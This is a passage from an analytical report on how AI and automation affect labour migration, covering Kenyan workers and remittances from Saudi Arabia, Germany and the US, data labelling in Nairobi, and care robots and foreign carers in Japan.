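| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $652.5m | $622.6m | −5% |
| United Kingdom | $78.4m | $100.4m | +28% |
| Australia | $56.0m | $65.3m | +17% |
| Germany | $46.5m | $56.7m | +22% |
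| United Arab Emirates | $37.2m | $51.0m | +37% |
| Saudi Arabia | $98.7m | $47.0m | −52% |

Remittances to Kenya from the United States have since weakened, falling 12.4 per cent in the year to August (Ncube, *Kenya Remittances From US Fall 12.4% Through August*, 2026). In October they were $178 million, 28 per cent less than a year earlier, although higher remittances from the Emirates and African countries offset most of the fall (The Rio Times, *US Remittances to Kenya Fall 28% in October*, 2026).

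Migrants alone are unlikely to have caused that October swing. The American shortfall was about $70 million. To make up half of it, more than 200,000 extra Kenyans in other African countries or the Emirates would each have had to send $170 that month, or a smaller number of well-paid ones would have had to send much more. Some of the change may come from transfer companies routing American money through another African country or Dubai. If so, Kenyans in the United States are sending more than the figures suggest. Business Daily's *Kenya’s diaspora inflows from Africa overtake UK, Saudi Arabia* presents a 44 per cent rise in money from African countries, to about $324 million in the first nine months of 2026, as a sign of the continent's growing importance for jobs, but rerouting would weaken that interpretation too.

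### Nurses in Texas, maids in Riyadh

Many Kenyans in the United States went there to study or through family, and a large share have degrees. They work as nurses and care-home aides, and in software, accounting and other office jobs. Language models can already do a good deal of the office work but much less of the nursing. Settled nurses can also change employers, and the many Kenyans with American citizenship can stay if they lose a job.

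Most Kenyan women in Saudi Arabia are domestic workers on two-year contracts, and many of the men are guards, drivers or labourers. AI that writes and codes hardly affects them. Their jobs are exposed to driverless cars and eventually to household robots, but for now the bigger threat is that employers can hire Ethiopians or Ugandans instead. They work under the Gulf's sponsorship system, so a woman who loses her job usually has to go home.

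The fall in remittances from Saudi Arabia has hurt the second group badly. They dropped by a quarter in 2025, to $302 million, according to ITWeb Africa's *UK leads the pack in Kenyan remittances*. In the first nine months of 2026 they were $121.5 million, compared with $251.3 million in the same period of 2025. The central bank's governor, Kamau Thugge, told MPs that Saudi reforms favouring skilled workers had reduced the number of Kenyans there, but did not say by how much (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)).

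Thugge had earlier also blamed the war in the Gulf and a new 15 per cent Saudi value-added tax on money transfers, but neither explains the fall well. Judging by the annual figures, remittances from Saudi Arabia had already fallen to about $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, before the war began. That was roughly half their level at the start of the year. If the tax applies only to the transfer fee, as value-added tax usually does, it would add 3 riyals to a 20-riyal charge.

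The Saudi skill-based work permits that Khusoko mentions fit the timing better because they began in mid-2025. But Saudi Arabia regulates domestic workers separately from company employees, so the permits may not explain why fewer maids are sending money. The women could also be using informal channels, or Saudi families could be hiring other nationalities. Nothing suggests that automation contributed to the decline.

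### The drive to send workers abroad

President William Ruto, who took office in 2022, has made jobs abroad a central part of his economic policy because formal jobs are scarce at home. His ministers have spoken of placing up to a million Kenyans abroad each year. Kenya added about 780,000 jobs in 2024, roughly the number of young people who enter the labour market each year, but nine in ten of those jobs were informal, such as hawking or casual labour.

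A million workers who each sent home $170 a month would add $2 billion a year, 40 per cent of current remittances. Remittances rose by $92 million in 2025, the amount that 45,000 such workers would send in a year. Gains elsewhere outweighed the Saudi losses that year, but even so, the total does not suggest migration on the scale the government wants.

Kenya has signed labour agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the Emirates, Britain and Germany, among others. In late 2023 it also agreed to send 1,500 farm workers to Israel, which had lost thousands of Thai and Palestinian workers after the Hamas attack. The labour ministry promised them about $1,500 a month, while a Kenyan domestic worker in Saudi Arabia earns about $240. The gap reflects the host countries' wage laws rather than Kenya's negotiating skill, since Israel's minimum wage covers foreign farm workers and Saudi Arabia has none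 for foreign domestic workers.

#### Abuse in Saudi Arabia

Amnesty International interviewed more than 70 Kenyan women who had worked in Saudi homes for a report published in 2025. They typically worked at least 16 hours a day, many without a day off, and Amnesty calculated that they earned about $0.50 an hour. Women described employers who took their passports, locked them in and raped them. Amnesty did not pick the women at random, so the interviews cannot show how common the worst abuse is, but the low pay matches what Saudi employers openly offer.

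The New York Times reported in March 2025 that at least 274 Kenyan workers, mostly women, had died in Saudi Arabia in five years. Amnesty estimates that about 150,000 Kenyan domestic workers are in the country, so the number of deaths alone doesn't prove that the work is unusually deadly. More troublingly, the newspaper found that autopsies labelled deaths as natural even where bodies had burns or other injuries.

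The same investigation found that Kenyan politicians profit from the trade. One of Ruto's senior advisers had owned a recruitment agency and his brother still did, and the vice-chairman of the parliamentary committee on labour owned another. Women who called their agencies for help were therefore sometimes calling companies owned by the people responsible for regulating them.

### What Kenya obtained from Riyadh

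Kenya banned sending domestic workers to the Middle East in 2014, after reports of abuse, and lifted the ban in 2017 with new labour agreements and newly vetted recruiters. Women kept leaving during the ban, some through neighbouring countries. In 2021 the foreign ministry asked for another ban after counting 89 deaths in Saudi Arabia in under two years, but the labour ministry did not impose one.

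The 2017 agreement with Saudi Arabia gave Kenyan workers a standard contract, pay through a bank account and a way to complain, much like Saudi agreements with other sending countries. It did not give them the $400 monthly wage set for Filipinas. The terms it did include would be valuable if they were enforced, but a woman who can't leave the house has trouble using a hotline.

As a newer supplier, Kenya had good reasons to accept lower wages than the Philippines. It entered the market as the cheaper choice, without the reputation that made some Saudi families pay extra for Filipinas. If it had asked for the same wage, recruiters could have turned to Ethiopia. Kenyan workers also have poorly paid alternatives at home, where the legal minimum for a domestic worker in Nairobi is about $125 a month and many earn less.

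That explains why Kenya could not match the Philippines, but not why it asked for so little. Kenya could have borne the loss of Saudi remittances in a dispute, since they made up about 8 per cent of its total in 2024. The Philippines has risked several disputes with Gulf states when a similarly small share of its income was at stake. But Ruto's government had promised voters large numbers of jobs abroad, so a ban would have been embarrassing, and recruiters also had an interest in avoiding one.

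Suppose Kenya insisted on the Filipinas' wage, and hiring fell by 45 per cent, roughly as it did for Filipinas when Manila imposed the $400 minimum. Pay would rise from 900 to 1,500 riyals. For every 100 women hired before, 55 would still get jobs, and together they would earn 92 per cent of the old total. The workers' families as a group would lose little, but recruiters would lose nearly half their fees. Hiring might fall further in Kenya's case, because Saudi families have less reason to prefer Kenyans. Even so, a government that cared mainly about remittances could reasonably have taken that risk, but one that cared mainly about how many workers left, or that owned a recruitment agency, would not have.

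Automation barely affects this bargain yet, because a Saudi family would have no reason to rent a household robot instead of hiring a Kenyan worker until the robot could do nearly all of her job.

### The agreement with Germany

Ruto and Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, signed a migration partnership in Berlin in September 2024. The agreement does not specify how many Kenyans Germany will take, and the German interior ministry called press reports of 250,000 false. That figure was implausible, since Germany issued about 200,000 work visas to people of all nationalities in 2024.

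Kenya's agreement with Germany makes it easier for Kenyans to get visas for work, study and vocational training. IT specialists can qualify through experience, without a degree. In return, Kenya promised to take back citizens who have no right to stay in Germany, even if their identity documents have expired. This applied to only several hundred people, so Kenya gave up little. The promise mattered to the German government because voters were angry about migration. This is one of the few cases where Kenya had something to trade other than cheap labour.

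A company in Flensburg, Germany, trained the first recruits, five bus drivers, in a pilot scheme. Remittances suggest a rough upper limit on how many have followed. Quarterly transfers from Germany rose by $10.2 million between early 2025 and early 2026, and the stronger euro explains about half of that. If new arrivals had sent all the rest, at $385 a month each, there would be about 4,000. There are probably far fewer, since Kenyans already living in Germany may also have sent more.

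Getting qualifications recognised is the slowest part of moving to Germany for work. Nursing is regulated there, and the authorities in each state compare a foreign nurse's training with the German course. A Kenyan nurse usually needs upper-intermediate German and then an adaptation course or an exam. Until she has finished, she can work only as an assistant. A Kenyan bus driver has to pass the German driving tests and earn a professional qualification. For other trades, a 2024 rule lets some workers with two years of training and basic German start the job and apply for recognition afterwards.

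The pay justifies a long wait. A qualified nurse in German elderly care must earn at least about €21 an hour, or some $3,850 a month. A tenth of that is $385, more than twice what a domestic worker in Riyadh can send home by remitting 70 per cent of her wage. After a few years the nurse can settle permanently and change employers freely. Being able to leave an employer who treats her badly protects her more than any clause Kenya has negotiated in the Gulf.

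Only part of the move is into work that is harder to automate. Nursing is a good choice, because the job combines judgement with physical care and Germany is short of nurses. IT is a bad choice, because computing jobs score near the top of the American scale of AI exposure quoted earlier, and AI has learned to do the tasks of junior programmers without degrees. Bus driving is in between. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since 2021, and a driver who arrives at 25 has 40 years of work ahead of him.

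The German route cannot replace the Saudi one either. Training a nurse takes three years or more, and learning German and obtaining recognition takes perhaps another two. Most women who go to Riyadh lack the schooling to begin nursing training. Some doctors and nurses in Kenya worry that Germany will take staff the country needs. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens 2025) argues that this fear is often exaggerated. When the United States expanded visas for nurses between 2000 and 2007, so many more Filipinos trained as nurses that the Philippines ended up with more nurses at home, despite the departures. But private nursing schools there expanded fast to meet the demand, and Kenya would need a similar expansion. Kenya has also often had unemployed nurses because county governments could not afford to hire them.

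### Data work in Nairobi

AI companies need people to label data, for example by marking pedestrians in photographs or sorting violent text from harmless text. Social media companies need content moderators to remove abuse. Nairobi became a centre for both kinds of work because it has many English-speaking graduates who can't find other jobs.

The best-known employer is Sama, an American outsourcing company. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a filter for its models. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 rate also covered its offices and managers.

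The most junior labellers received a basic salary of $170 a month and about $70 in bonuses for the explicit material. The total, about $240, is what a Kenyan maid earns in Riyadh. Unlike the maid, the labeller has to pay for food and rent, but she goes home in the evening. Such jobs therefore give the young Kenyans who can get them a better alternative to working abroad, as call centres do in the Philippines, but few of the women bound for Saudi Arabia could get one.

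#### The court cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging forced labour and union-busting. Sama stopped moderating for Meta in early 2023 and dismissed about 260 people. More than 180 moderators then sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over, saying that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them. A psychiatrist who examined them for the case diagnosed more than 140 with post-traumatic stress disorder.

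Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it did not employ the moderators and had no business in Kenya. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed and let both cases proceed. If a foreign client can be liable for the people its contractor hires, workers can bargain with the company that has the money. That liability also gives clients a reason to leave Kenya, and a contractor in Ghana has since done moderation work for Meta.

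Ruto sided with the employers, telling young Kenyans at a meeting in December 2024 that his government was changing the law so that nobody could take outsourcing firms to court again over such cases. The proposal would make the local contractor liable, not the foreign client. As with Saudi Arabia, the government chose more jobs over better terms, this time after workers had gained some leverage themselves.

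#### Is AI automating the work?

AI has already taken over much of the simple labelling. Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on sorting tweets and news articles by topic and stance in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent.

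Workers in Nairobi can't compete with the model on price. At $12.50 an hour, a nine-hour shift cost OpenAI $112.50. Workers told Time that they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a shift, while Sama said 70, so each passage cost between 45 cents and $1.61. The passages were longer than tweets, and somebody has to check the model's labels, but the human price is more than a hundred times the model's. Workers' pay is such a small part of that price that cutting wages wouldn't save the jobs.

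Low-paid labellers helped build the tools that now do their work. Content moderation is also becoming more automated. TikTok has cut moderators in several countries, and its software removes most rule-breaking videos. The remaining moderators review the cases the software can't decide, which are often the most disturbing.

Demand for human data has shifted towards doctors, lawyers and programmers who can judge difficult answers, and towards people who film physical tasks to train robots. Kenyan graduates could do some of the expert work if clients trust their qualifications, and anyone with a phone could do the filming. Either kind of work can end suddenly. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its workers in Kenya with almost no notice, and they had no contract to withdraw from or government official to call.

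### Will a young population help?

On paper, demographic trends favour Kenya. According to Clemens, if nobody migrated, the number of people aged 20 to 64 would fall sharply across Europe and much of East Asia between 2026 and 2046, and would also fall in the United States. African countries would supply most of the world's new workers, followed by South Asia. Several of Kenya's competitors are ageing too. Indonesia, which also sends domestic workers to the Gulf, has 8.9 people of working age for each person over 65 and will have 4.5 in 2046, so more Indonesian women will have parents to look after at home.

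Clemens sees the coming labour shortage as a historic opportunity for poorer countries. He accepts that automation can help ageing economies for a while, but argues that growth eventually stalls without more people to produce new ideas. That claim already looks shaky because AI now contributes to research. It also has little bearing on maids and drivers, whom machines could replace whether or not the economy keeps growing.

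A global shortage of workers doesn't necessarily help any one country that sends them abroad. Africa's young people are spread across more than 50 countries that compete for the same visas. Sub-Saharan Africa's working-age population is growing by more than 20 million a year, while the European Union's is shrinking by one or two million. Even if the EU replaced every missing worker with an African, more than nine in ten of Africa's additional workers would still need jobs somewhere else. China is losing more workers than any other country, but it admits few foreigners and installs over half of the world's new industrial robots.

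A shortage of German nurses makes local nurses more expensive to hire, but Kenyan nurses still have to compete with Ghanaian ones. African wages abroad would rise if destination countries let employers recruit so many migrants that they had to compete for them, or if those countries set one minimum wage for everyone, as Israel and Germany do. Kenya has little influence over either. The demographic argument is therefore more convincing about how many Kenyans will work abroad than about what terms their government can demand.

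#### More destinations

Kenya's best protection so far has been having workers in many countries. Remittances from Saudi Arabia more than halved in the first nine months of 2026, a loss of $130 million, but a rise in money recorded as coming from the rest of Africa offset $98 million of that on its own. Total remittances fell only slightly. Tajikistan could not have absorbed a similar fall in remittances from Russia.

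Money transfers could also become cheaper. Sending $200 to sub-Saharan Africa cost almost 9 per cent in early 2025, compared with a world average of 6.4 per cent. Huang notes that AI is reducing these costs by automating identity and fraud checks. If Kenyans paid the regional average and it fell to the world average, they would save about $130 million a year, more than the increase in remittances in 2025. However, they probably already pay less than the regional average because of Kenya's mobile-money network.

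Spreading workers across countries protects Kenya much better against a new Saudi visa rule than against automation. The visa rule affects only jobs in Saudi Arabia, but software that does a bookkeeper's job goes on sale in Dallas, Dubai and Nairobi in the same week. Ten more agreements to place IT workers abroad would give Kenya little protection from AI. Training electricians and nurses would give it more, even if most of them went to the same country.

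## Care robots and foreign care workers in Japan

Japan has increased its use of both care robots and foreign care workers, although it was probably the rich country most likely to choose robots over migrants. It has the oldest population of any large country, builds many of the world's robots and for decades admitted few low-paid foreign workers. Since 2022 its care homes have been buying machines quickly, mostly to monitor residents and keep records, and the number of foreign carers on the main visa has more than quadrupled.

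People aged 65 and over made up 29.3 per cent of Japan's population in 2024. The health ministry estimates that the country needs 2.4 million care workers in the 2026 fiscal year and will need 2.72 million in 2040. It had 2.15 million in 2022 and slightly fewer in 2023.

South Africa's mines raised pay when the Malawians left, but Japanese nursing homes can't easily do the same because the government sets their fees. In 2017 the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour, only 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage. A home that can't find staff at that wage can buy machines, recruit abroad or leave beds empty.

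### The machines and how homes use them

Japan's government counts a device as a care robot if it senses something, makes a decision and acts on it. The definition covers a lot of equipment that doesn't look like a robot. The most common type is a sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Lifting aids include powered suits that carers wear and frames that move a resident from bed to wheelchair. Some toileting devices predict when a resident will need the toilet, and others dispose of the waste.

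The government has subsidised companies to develop these machines since 2013, and since 2015 it has given prefectures money they can use to help homes buy them. In 2017 a typical subsidy covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered one. Care insurance now also pays homes a monthly bonus for using technology to save work. In August 2025, 22.1 per cent of eligible services claimed the lower rate, but only 2.7 per cent claimed the higher one, which requires sensors for every resident.

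The figures below come from a health ministry survey in autumn 2025. The first column covers residential services, and the other two also include day centres and home care. Prices are converted at 150 yen to the dollar.

| Equipment | Residential services that have it | Average price per device | Buyers that have stopped using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | $1,700 | 1.8% |
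| Bathing aids | 26.2% | $22,100 | 2.7% |
| Lifting aids | 15.8% | $3,800 | 18.7% |
| Walking and moving aids | 4.4% | $3,500 | 11.8% |
| Communication robots | 2.9% | $2,600 | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | $2,800 | 12.8% |

Only 35 per cent of the services that the ministry contacted replied, and services that use technology may have been more likely to reply. But the trend is clear for sensors, which 30.0 per cent of residential services had in the 2022 fiscal year.

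The sensors have changed how staff work more than how many there are. Of the services that use sensors, 40.4 per cent had replaced some regular night rounds with visits to residents who needed help, and 35.8 per cent did rounds less often. Only 3.3 per cent had cut the number of night staff. A sensor can detect a fall, but staff still have to help the resident up, and regulations set a minimum number of staff at night.

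A lifting aid can save time without reducing the number of carers a home needs. Suppose ten residents each need moving six times a day, and each move takes two carers five minutes, or ten minutes of labour. If one carer with a lifting aid can do it in eight minutes, the home saves two minutes a move and two hours a day. At 1,300 yen an hour, that is worth about $6,300 a year, enough to pay for two devices in a little over a year. But the savings are spread across the day in two-minute pieces, so the home can't drop a shift. If the move takes one carer ten minutes with the device, it saves no labour at all, though it may still reduce strain on the carer's back. Carers who are in a hurry may go back to lifting by hand, which could be one reason almost a fifth of buyers have given up on the devices.

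Among services with no care technology, 67.9 per cent blamed the purchase price and 48.8 per cent the running costs.

### Robots and staffing in nursing homes

The best-known evidence on how care robots affect jobs comes from *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. About 26 per cent of these homes had at least one robot. The average home employed 42 care workers and eight nurses.

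A simple comparison of homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home that can't find staff may buy robots for that very reason. Robots would then seem to reduce staffing when the shortage came first. The economists used the subsidies to get around this problem. Each prefecture planned to subsidise a certain number of robots, from none to 1.16 per nursing home. The analysis had two steps:

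1. Predict whether a home has a robot from its prefecture's plan, allowing for the home's size, its residents' needs and the local labour market.
2. Compare staffing in homes with a higher and a lower predicted chance of having one.

This works only if the plans affected staffing solely through robots. That can't be proved, but prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets and numbers of old people.

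The simple comparison showed that homes with robots had 3 to 8 per cent more staff. The two-step method showed that they had 28 per cent more care workers, 39 per cent more nurses and 26 per cent more staff overall. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. Staff turnover was lower, but not by a statistically significant amount.

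An increase of 28 per cent is hard to believe as a measure of extra work. It would mean about 12 more care workers in an average home, although the most common robot was a bed sensor and revenue grew no faster in homes with robots. Because the survey counted people rather than hours, a home that replaced four full-time workers with ten people working 16 hours a week would show six more employees for the same total hours. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically significant, which would fit some replacement of this kind. The study is therefore good evidence that robots did not greatly reduce the number of staff in nursing homes, but weaker evidence that they created more paid work.

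*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found that regular nurses earned less per month in nursing homes with robots. The economists interpret this as a sign of a lighter workload. If nurses were working fewer paid night shifts, for example, some may not have welcomed the change.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* followed homes over time and recorded which tasks the robots did. Employment and retention rose with robot use, most clearly for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact. Homes with robots also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bedsores. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to walk more. These are associations, so better management could explain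 some of them.

### The growth in foreign carers

Foreign carers can enter Japan by four routes. The oldest is a set of trade agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, under which about 3,000 people were working in early 2026. Another is the technical intern programme, whose official purpose is to pass on skills to poorer countries. It had about 20,000 care trainees at the end of 2024. A third is the visa for certified care workers, which about 14,000 people hold. They have passed a national exam and can bring their families and stay indefinitely.

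The fourth and by far the largest is the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which began in 2019. Applicants must pass a care test and a Japanese test, unless they have already completed an internship. They can normally work for up to five years and can't bring their families. The Immigration Services Agency counted 74,745 carers on this visa at the end of March 2026, up 26,332 in a year. Some of the increase came from trainees changing visas rather than from new arrivals. In all, roughly one in twenty care workers in Japan is foreign.

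The latest figures by nationality, from 法務省, Japan's justice ministry, are for the end of 2025:

| Specified Skilled Workers in care | June 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 9,760 | 21,139 | +117% |
| Myanmar | 8,083 | 19,803 | +145% |
| Vietnam | 8,970 | 10,401 | +16% |
| Nepal | 2,743 | 6,013 | +119% |
| Philippines | 4,092 | 5,704 | +39% |
| All countries | 36,719 | 67,871 | +85% |

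Vietnam supplies the most foreign carers across all visas but fell from second to third place on this visa. Growth in the number of carers from Indonesia and Myanmar more than made up for it.

In April 2027 Japan will replace the technical intern programme, which critics have long accused of supplying cheap labour and allowing abuse. The new system, Employment for Skill Development, openly aims to fill labour shortages. Trainees should reach the level of a Specified Skilled Worker after three years' work, and they will find it easier to change employers.

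#### Ceilings that assume automation

Japan caps the number of foreign workers it will admit to each industry. To set the cap, the Immigration Services Agency takes the industry's projected labour shortage and subtracts the part it expects to cover through higher productivity and hiring more people in Japan. If an industry is projected to lack 300,000 workers, and officials expect machines to do the work of 100,000 and local recruitment to supply 60,000, the cap is 140,000. Raising the forecast for machines by 20,000 would lower the cap by the same number, whether or not the machines worked.

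The Tribune reported that in December 2025 the government proposed cutting the ceiling for Specified Skilled Workers from 820,000 to about 805,000, citing higher productivity. The next month the cabinet adopted a ceiling of 805,700, which applies until March 2029. The cut was less than 2 per cent, so officials expected machines to do little more than they had already assumed.

The ceiling for Specified Skilled Workers in care fell from about 135,000 to 126,900. If the number of these workers keeps growing by 26,332 a year, it will reach that ceiling around March 2028, a year early. On 13 November 2026 the Immigration Services Agency proposed raising the ceiling to 146,900, according to 日本時事新聞's *育成就労・特定技能の運用方針改正案、介護の特定技能枠2万人増 建設は除雪従事に条件* (2026). The agency would take the extra 20,000 places from the new training system and leave the combined total at 160,700. At the current pace, the number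 of workers would reach the higher ceiling by the end of 2028.

Some politicians want to lower the ceiling on foreign workers. Ziegler's *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte* (2026) reports that earlier that month Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for policy on foreigners, called for this in the long term, arguing that AI would soon be able to do many tasks. Public support for admitting more foreign workers is also falling, and had already dropped to 62.3 per cent in 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Support for More Foreign Workers in Japan Falls below 60 Pct* (2026).

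Labour shortages have so far outweighed these doubts. In October 2026 the government decided to resume admitting foreign workers to prepare meals in hospitals, welfare facilities and schools from April 2027, as an emergency measure, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026).

### Do the robots replace foreign carers?

Nursing-home data provide no evidence that robots replace foreign care workers. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to employ immigrants, but the link disappeared when they used robot subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes that are short of staff or well managed may be more likely both to adopt robots and to hire immigrants. The subsidy test is weak because the data are from 2017, two years before the Specified Skilled Worker visa was introduced, when few nursing homes employed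 foreigners.

Japan's special nursing homes care for people with severe needs. *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026), a survey of their operators, found that 65.1 per cent employed foreigners. In the health ministry's survey, about 90 per cent of such homes had some kind of care technology. If both samples are representative, more than half of these homes have both foreign workers and care technology. Yet 64.0 per cent of special nursing homes still reported too few staff, and the average shortfall had grown by 1.9 people in a year, to 5.5.

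Some technology makes foreign carers more useful. The care record is often the hardest part of the job for someone who learned Japanese recently, and software can now translate it or turn speech into text. エヌ・ティ・ティ・データ経営研究所's *外国人介護人材の受入れ・定着にむけた効果的なICT機器等のツールの利用に関する調査研究事業報告書* (2025), a study for the health ministry, examines such tools. According to the ministry, the government and prefectures pay three-quarters of what employers of foreign carers spend on translation devices and multilingual record software.

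Technology has also helped open a new job to foreign care workers. Since April 2025, trainees and Specified Skilled Workers have been allowed to visit old people in their own homes, where they work without a colleague present. They can legally do this work only if their employers give them equipment, such as a phone or tablet connected to the office, for calling for help in an emergency.

In the earlier bargaining formula, today's care robots do little to lower *m*, the cost of the employer's best alternative, because a care home with sensors and lifts still needs almost as many people. A machine that could wash, dress and lift a person on its own would lower *m* more, but it would face much the same obstacles as a household robot in the Gulf, and a frail resident would be easier to injure.

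### What sending countries can ask for

Japan competes for carers with Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, so a worker with an offer elsewhere should be able to bargain for more in Japan. But a school-leaver from Java who has passed Japan's care test can't easily threaten to go to Germany instead. Germany pays a qualified nurse far more than the roughly $1,400 a month that the average Specified Skilled Worker in Japan earned in 2024. But as the Kenyans going to Germany have found, qualifying there takes years, and the German required is much more advanced than the Japanese a new carer needs in Japan.

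Taiwan is a more realistic alternative for her, but a worse one. Families there employ more than 200,000 live-in foreign carers, most of them Indonesian, at a minimum of 20,000 Taiwan dollars (about $630) a month. Taiwan raised the minimum for new contracts from 17,000 in 2022, partly because Indonesia had pressed for better terms. Indonesia had leverage because Taiwanese families depended on its citizens. Taiwan has since signed a labour agreement with India, which could weaken that leverage.

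South Korea has been slow to admit foreign carers. In 2024 it brought in 100 Filipina carers, mainly to look after children in Seoul, and paid them the Korean minimum wage. Many families found this too expensive, and the government shelved a plan to expand the scheme.

No sending country has a comparable position in Japan. Indonesia supplies 31 per cent of the carers on the main visa, but these Indonesians are only about 1 per cent of all care workers in Japan. A deployment ban would hurt the homes that employ them without threatening the system. Japan also holds its care tests in 13 other countries. By January 2026, 114,413 people had passed the Japanese-language test abroad, about 40,000 more than there were Specified Skilled Workers in care two months later. Some of the 40,000 had presumably worked in Japan and left or changed visas, but many must be waiting for a job. Homes say they are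 desperate for staff, but the cost and trouble of hiring from abroad put many off.

Competition has therefore changed how Japan recruits carers more than what it pays them. The health ministry funds seminars abroad, social media campaigns and part of care homes' recruitment costs. It also commissioned Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting to study how Japan could attract more carers, with separate working groups on India and Indonesia.

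Employers must pay Specified Skilled Workers at least as much as Japanese people in the same job. As in Hong Kong, this prevents one nationality from undercutting another, and it gives Japanese workers a reason to support the rule. Foreign carers' pay therefore depends mainly on the fees that the Japanese government sets, which Jakarta can't negotiate. Sending governments are more likely to win lower recruitment charges, free language training or easier family visas. The system that begins in 2027 should help a little, because Japan will in principle take trainees only from countries that have signed an agreement with it, and will cap what recruiters abroad can charge trainees.

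The remittances at risk are modest for now. If all 74,745 carers sent home $500 a month, their countries would together receive about $450 million a year. The Filipinos among them would send about $34 million, or 0.1 per cent of the remittances the Philippines receives.

### Robots or migrants?

Japan's experience bears on a wider dispute about whether rich countries will, or should, use machines in place of foreign workers.

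*Demographics and Automation* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, argues that ageing causes automation. Middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so when a country has fewer of them relative to older workers, that work becomes more expensive and firms have more reason to buy robots. The effect should be strongest in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and have tasks that machines can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries and found that ageing alone accounts for about a third of the differences in how fast they adopted industrial robots. They used past birth rates to check that robots were not causing the ageing.

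Care in Japan meets the first condition, because it depends on middle-aged workers, but not the second, because people can still do most of its tasks better than machines. That would explain why factories have used robots for decades while fewer than one care home in six has a lifting aid. Ageing also raises demand for care while shrinking the workforce, so a home that buys machines may still need more people. Even in factories, ageing and robot use are only loosely linked. Japan's stock of industrial robots fell by roughly a quarter between 2005 and 2015, partly because manufacturers were moving production abroad, even though the country was ageing faster than almost any other.

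Japanese prefectures that subsidised care robots in 2017 did not have noticeably older populations or worse labour shortages than the others, so both government policy and ageing influenced which care homes had robots.

The economist Lant Pritchett attributes the push to automate more to closed borders than to ageing. In *People Over Robots*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2023, he argues that rich countries have made labour artificially scarce by keeping out people who would gladly do the work. Companies and engineers then spend money and talent on replacing workers, although the world has plenty of them. Pritchett thinks this is wasteful and deprives poor people of their best chance to raise their incomes. He is also an advocate, having co-founded an organisation that promotes labour migration.

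The spread of machines on American farms after the braceros left supports Pritchett's argument, and so does the start of Japan's robot programme. When the government began to subsidise care robots in 2013, it recruited carers from abroad only through the small trade-agreement scheme. But homes kept adopting machines after the borders opened, which suggests that closed borders weren't the main reason for buying them. Monitoring sensors spread from 30 to 47 per cent of residential services in the same three years that the number of Specified Skilled Workers in care roughly quadrupled. These sensors don't replace migrants, so they aren't the kind of waste Pritchett has in mind. His argument may still apply to lifting robots, which were expensive to develop and which many buyers have abandoned.

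Clemens agrees with Pritchett that rich countries need migrants, but puts more weight on demography. Without migration, countries such as Italy and South Korea will have only 1.3 or 1.4 people of working age for each old person in twenty years. He argues that this scarcity is not good for workers, because fewer workers also produce less. To show what a migrant adds, he imagines a village with a farm owner, a labourer and a pensioner. The labourer may pay less in tax than he costs in health care, but without him the farm would produce much less, and the owner's taxes could not support the pensioner.

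The example applies well to Japan, where about 100,000 people a year leave a job to look after a relative. If a foreign carer lets a Japanese engineer stay at work, the state collects taxes from both of them. A bed sensor can't keep the engineer at work unless someone responds to its alerts. Toshihiro Menju, an expert on Japanese immigration policy, told DW in 2026 that robots and more working women could not fill the gap on their own.

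Evidence from Japan gives less support to the idea that workers are already scarce in the countries that send them. The number of Vietnamese carers in Japan is growing slowly, but better jobs in Vietnam and a weak yen are more likely causes than ageing. Vietnam had 6.7 people of working age for each old person in 2026 and will have 3.4 in 2046, but ageing over twenty years can't explain a change over eighteen months. Indonesia is also ageing, and it is sending more carers than ever.

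Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, an American software company that sells AI, takes nearly the opposite view. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI would leave enough jobs for a country's own citizens, especially those with vocational training, and that this made large-scale immigration hard to justify except for people with very specialised skills. His argument doesn't depend on robots that can do care work, because people who lost office jobs to software could become carers, electricians or builders, and employers would then have less need to recruit abroad.

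Japan's office workers would have to accept heavy work and pay little above the minimum wage if they moved into care. In one government survey, 14 per cent of people who had left care work blamed back pain. American growers failed to recruit Americans for the braceros' jobs even when the government helped them look. Unemployment in Japan is also low, so there are not yet many displaced clerks to show whether they would take care jobs. Higher pay could attract them, but the government would have to raise care fees, and with them taxes, insurance premiums or what old people pay.

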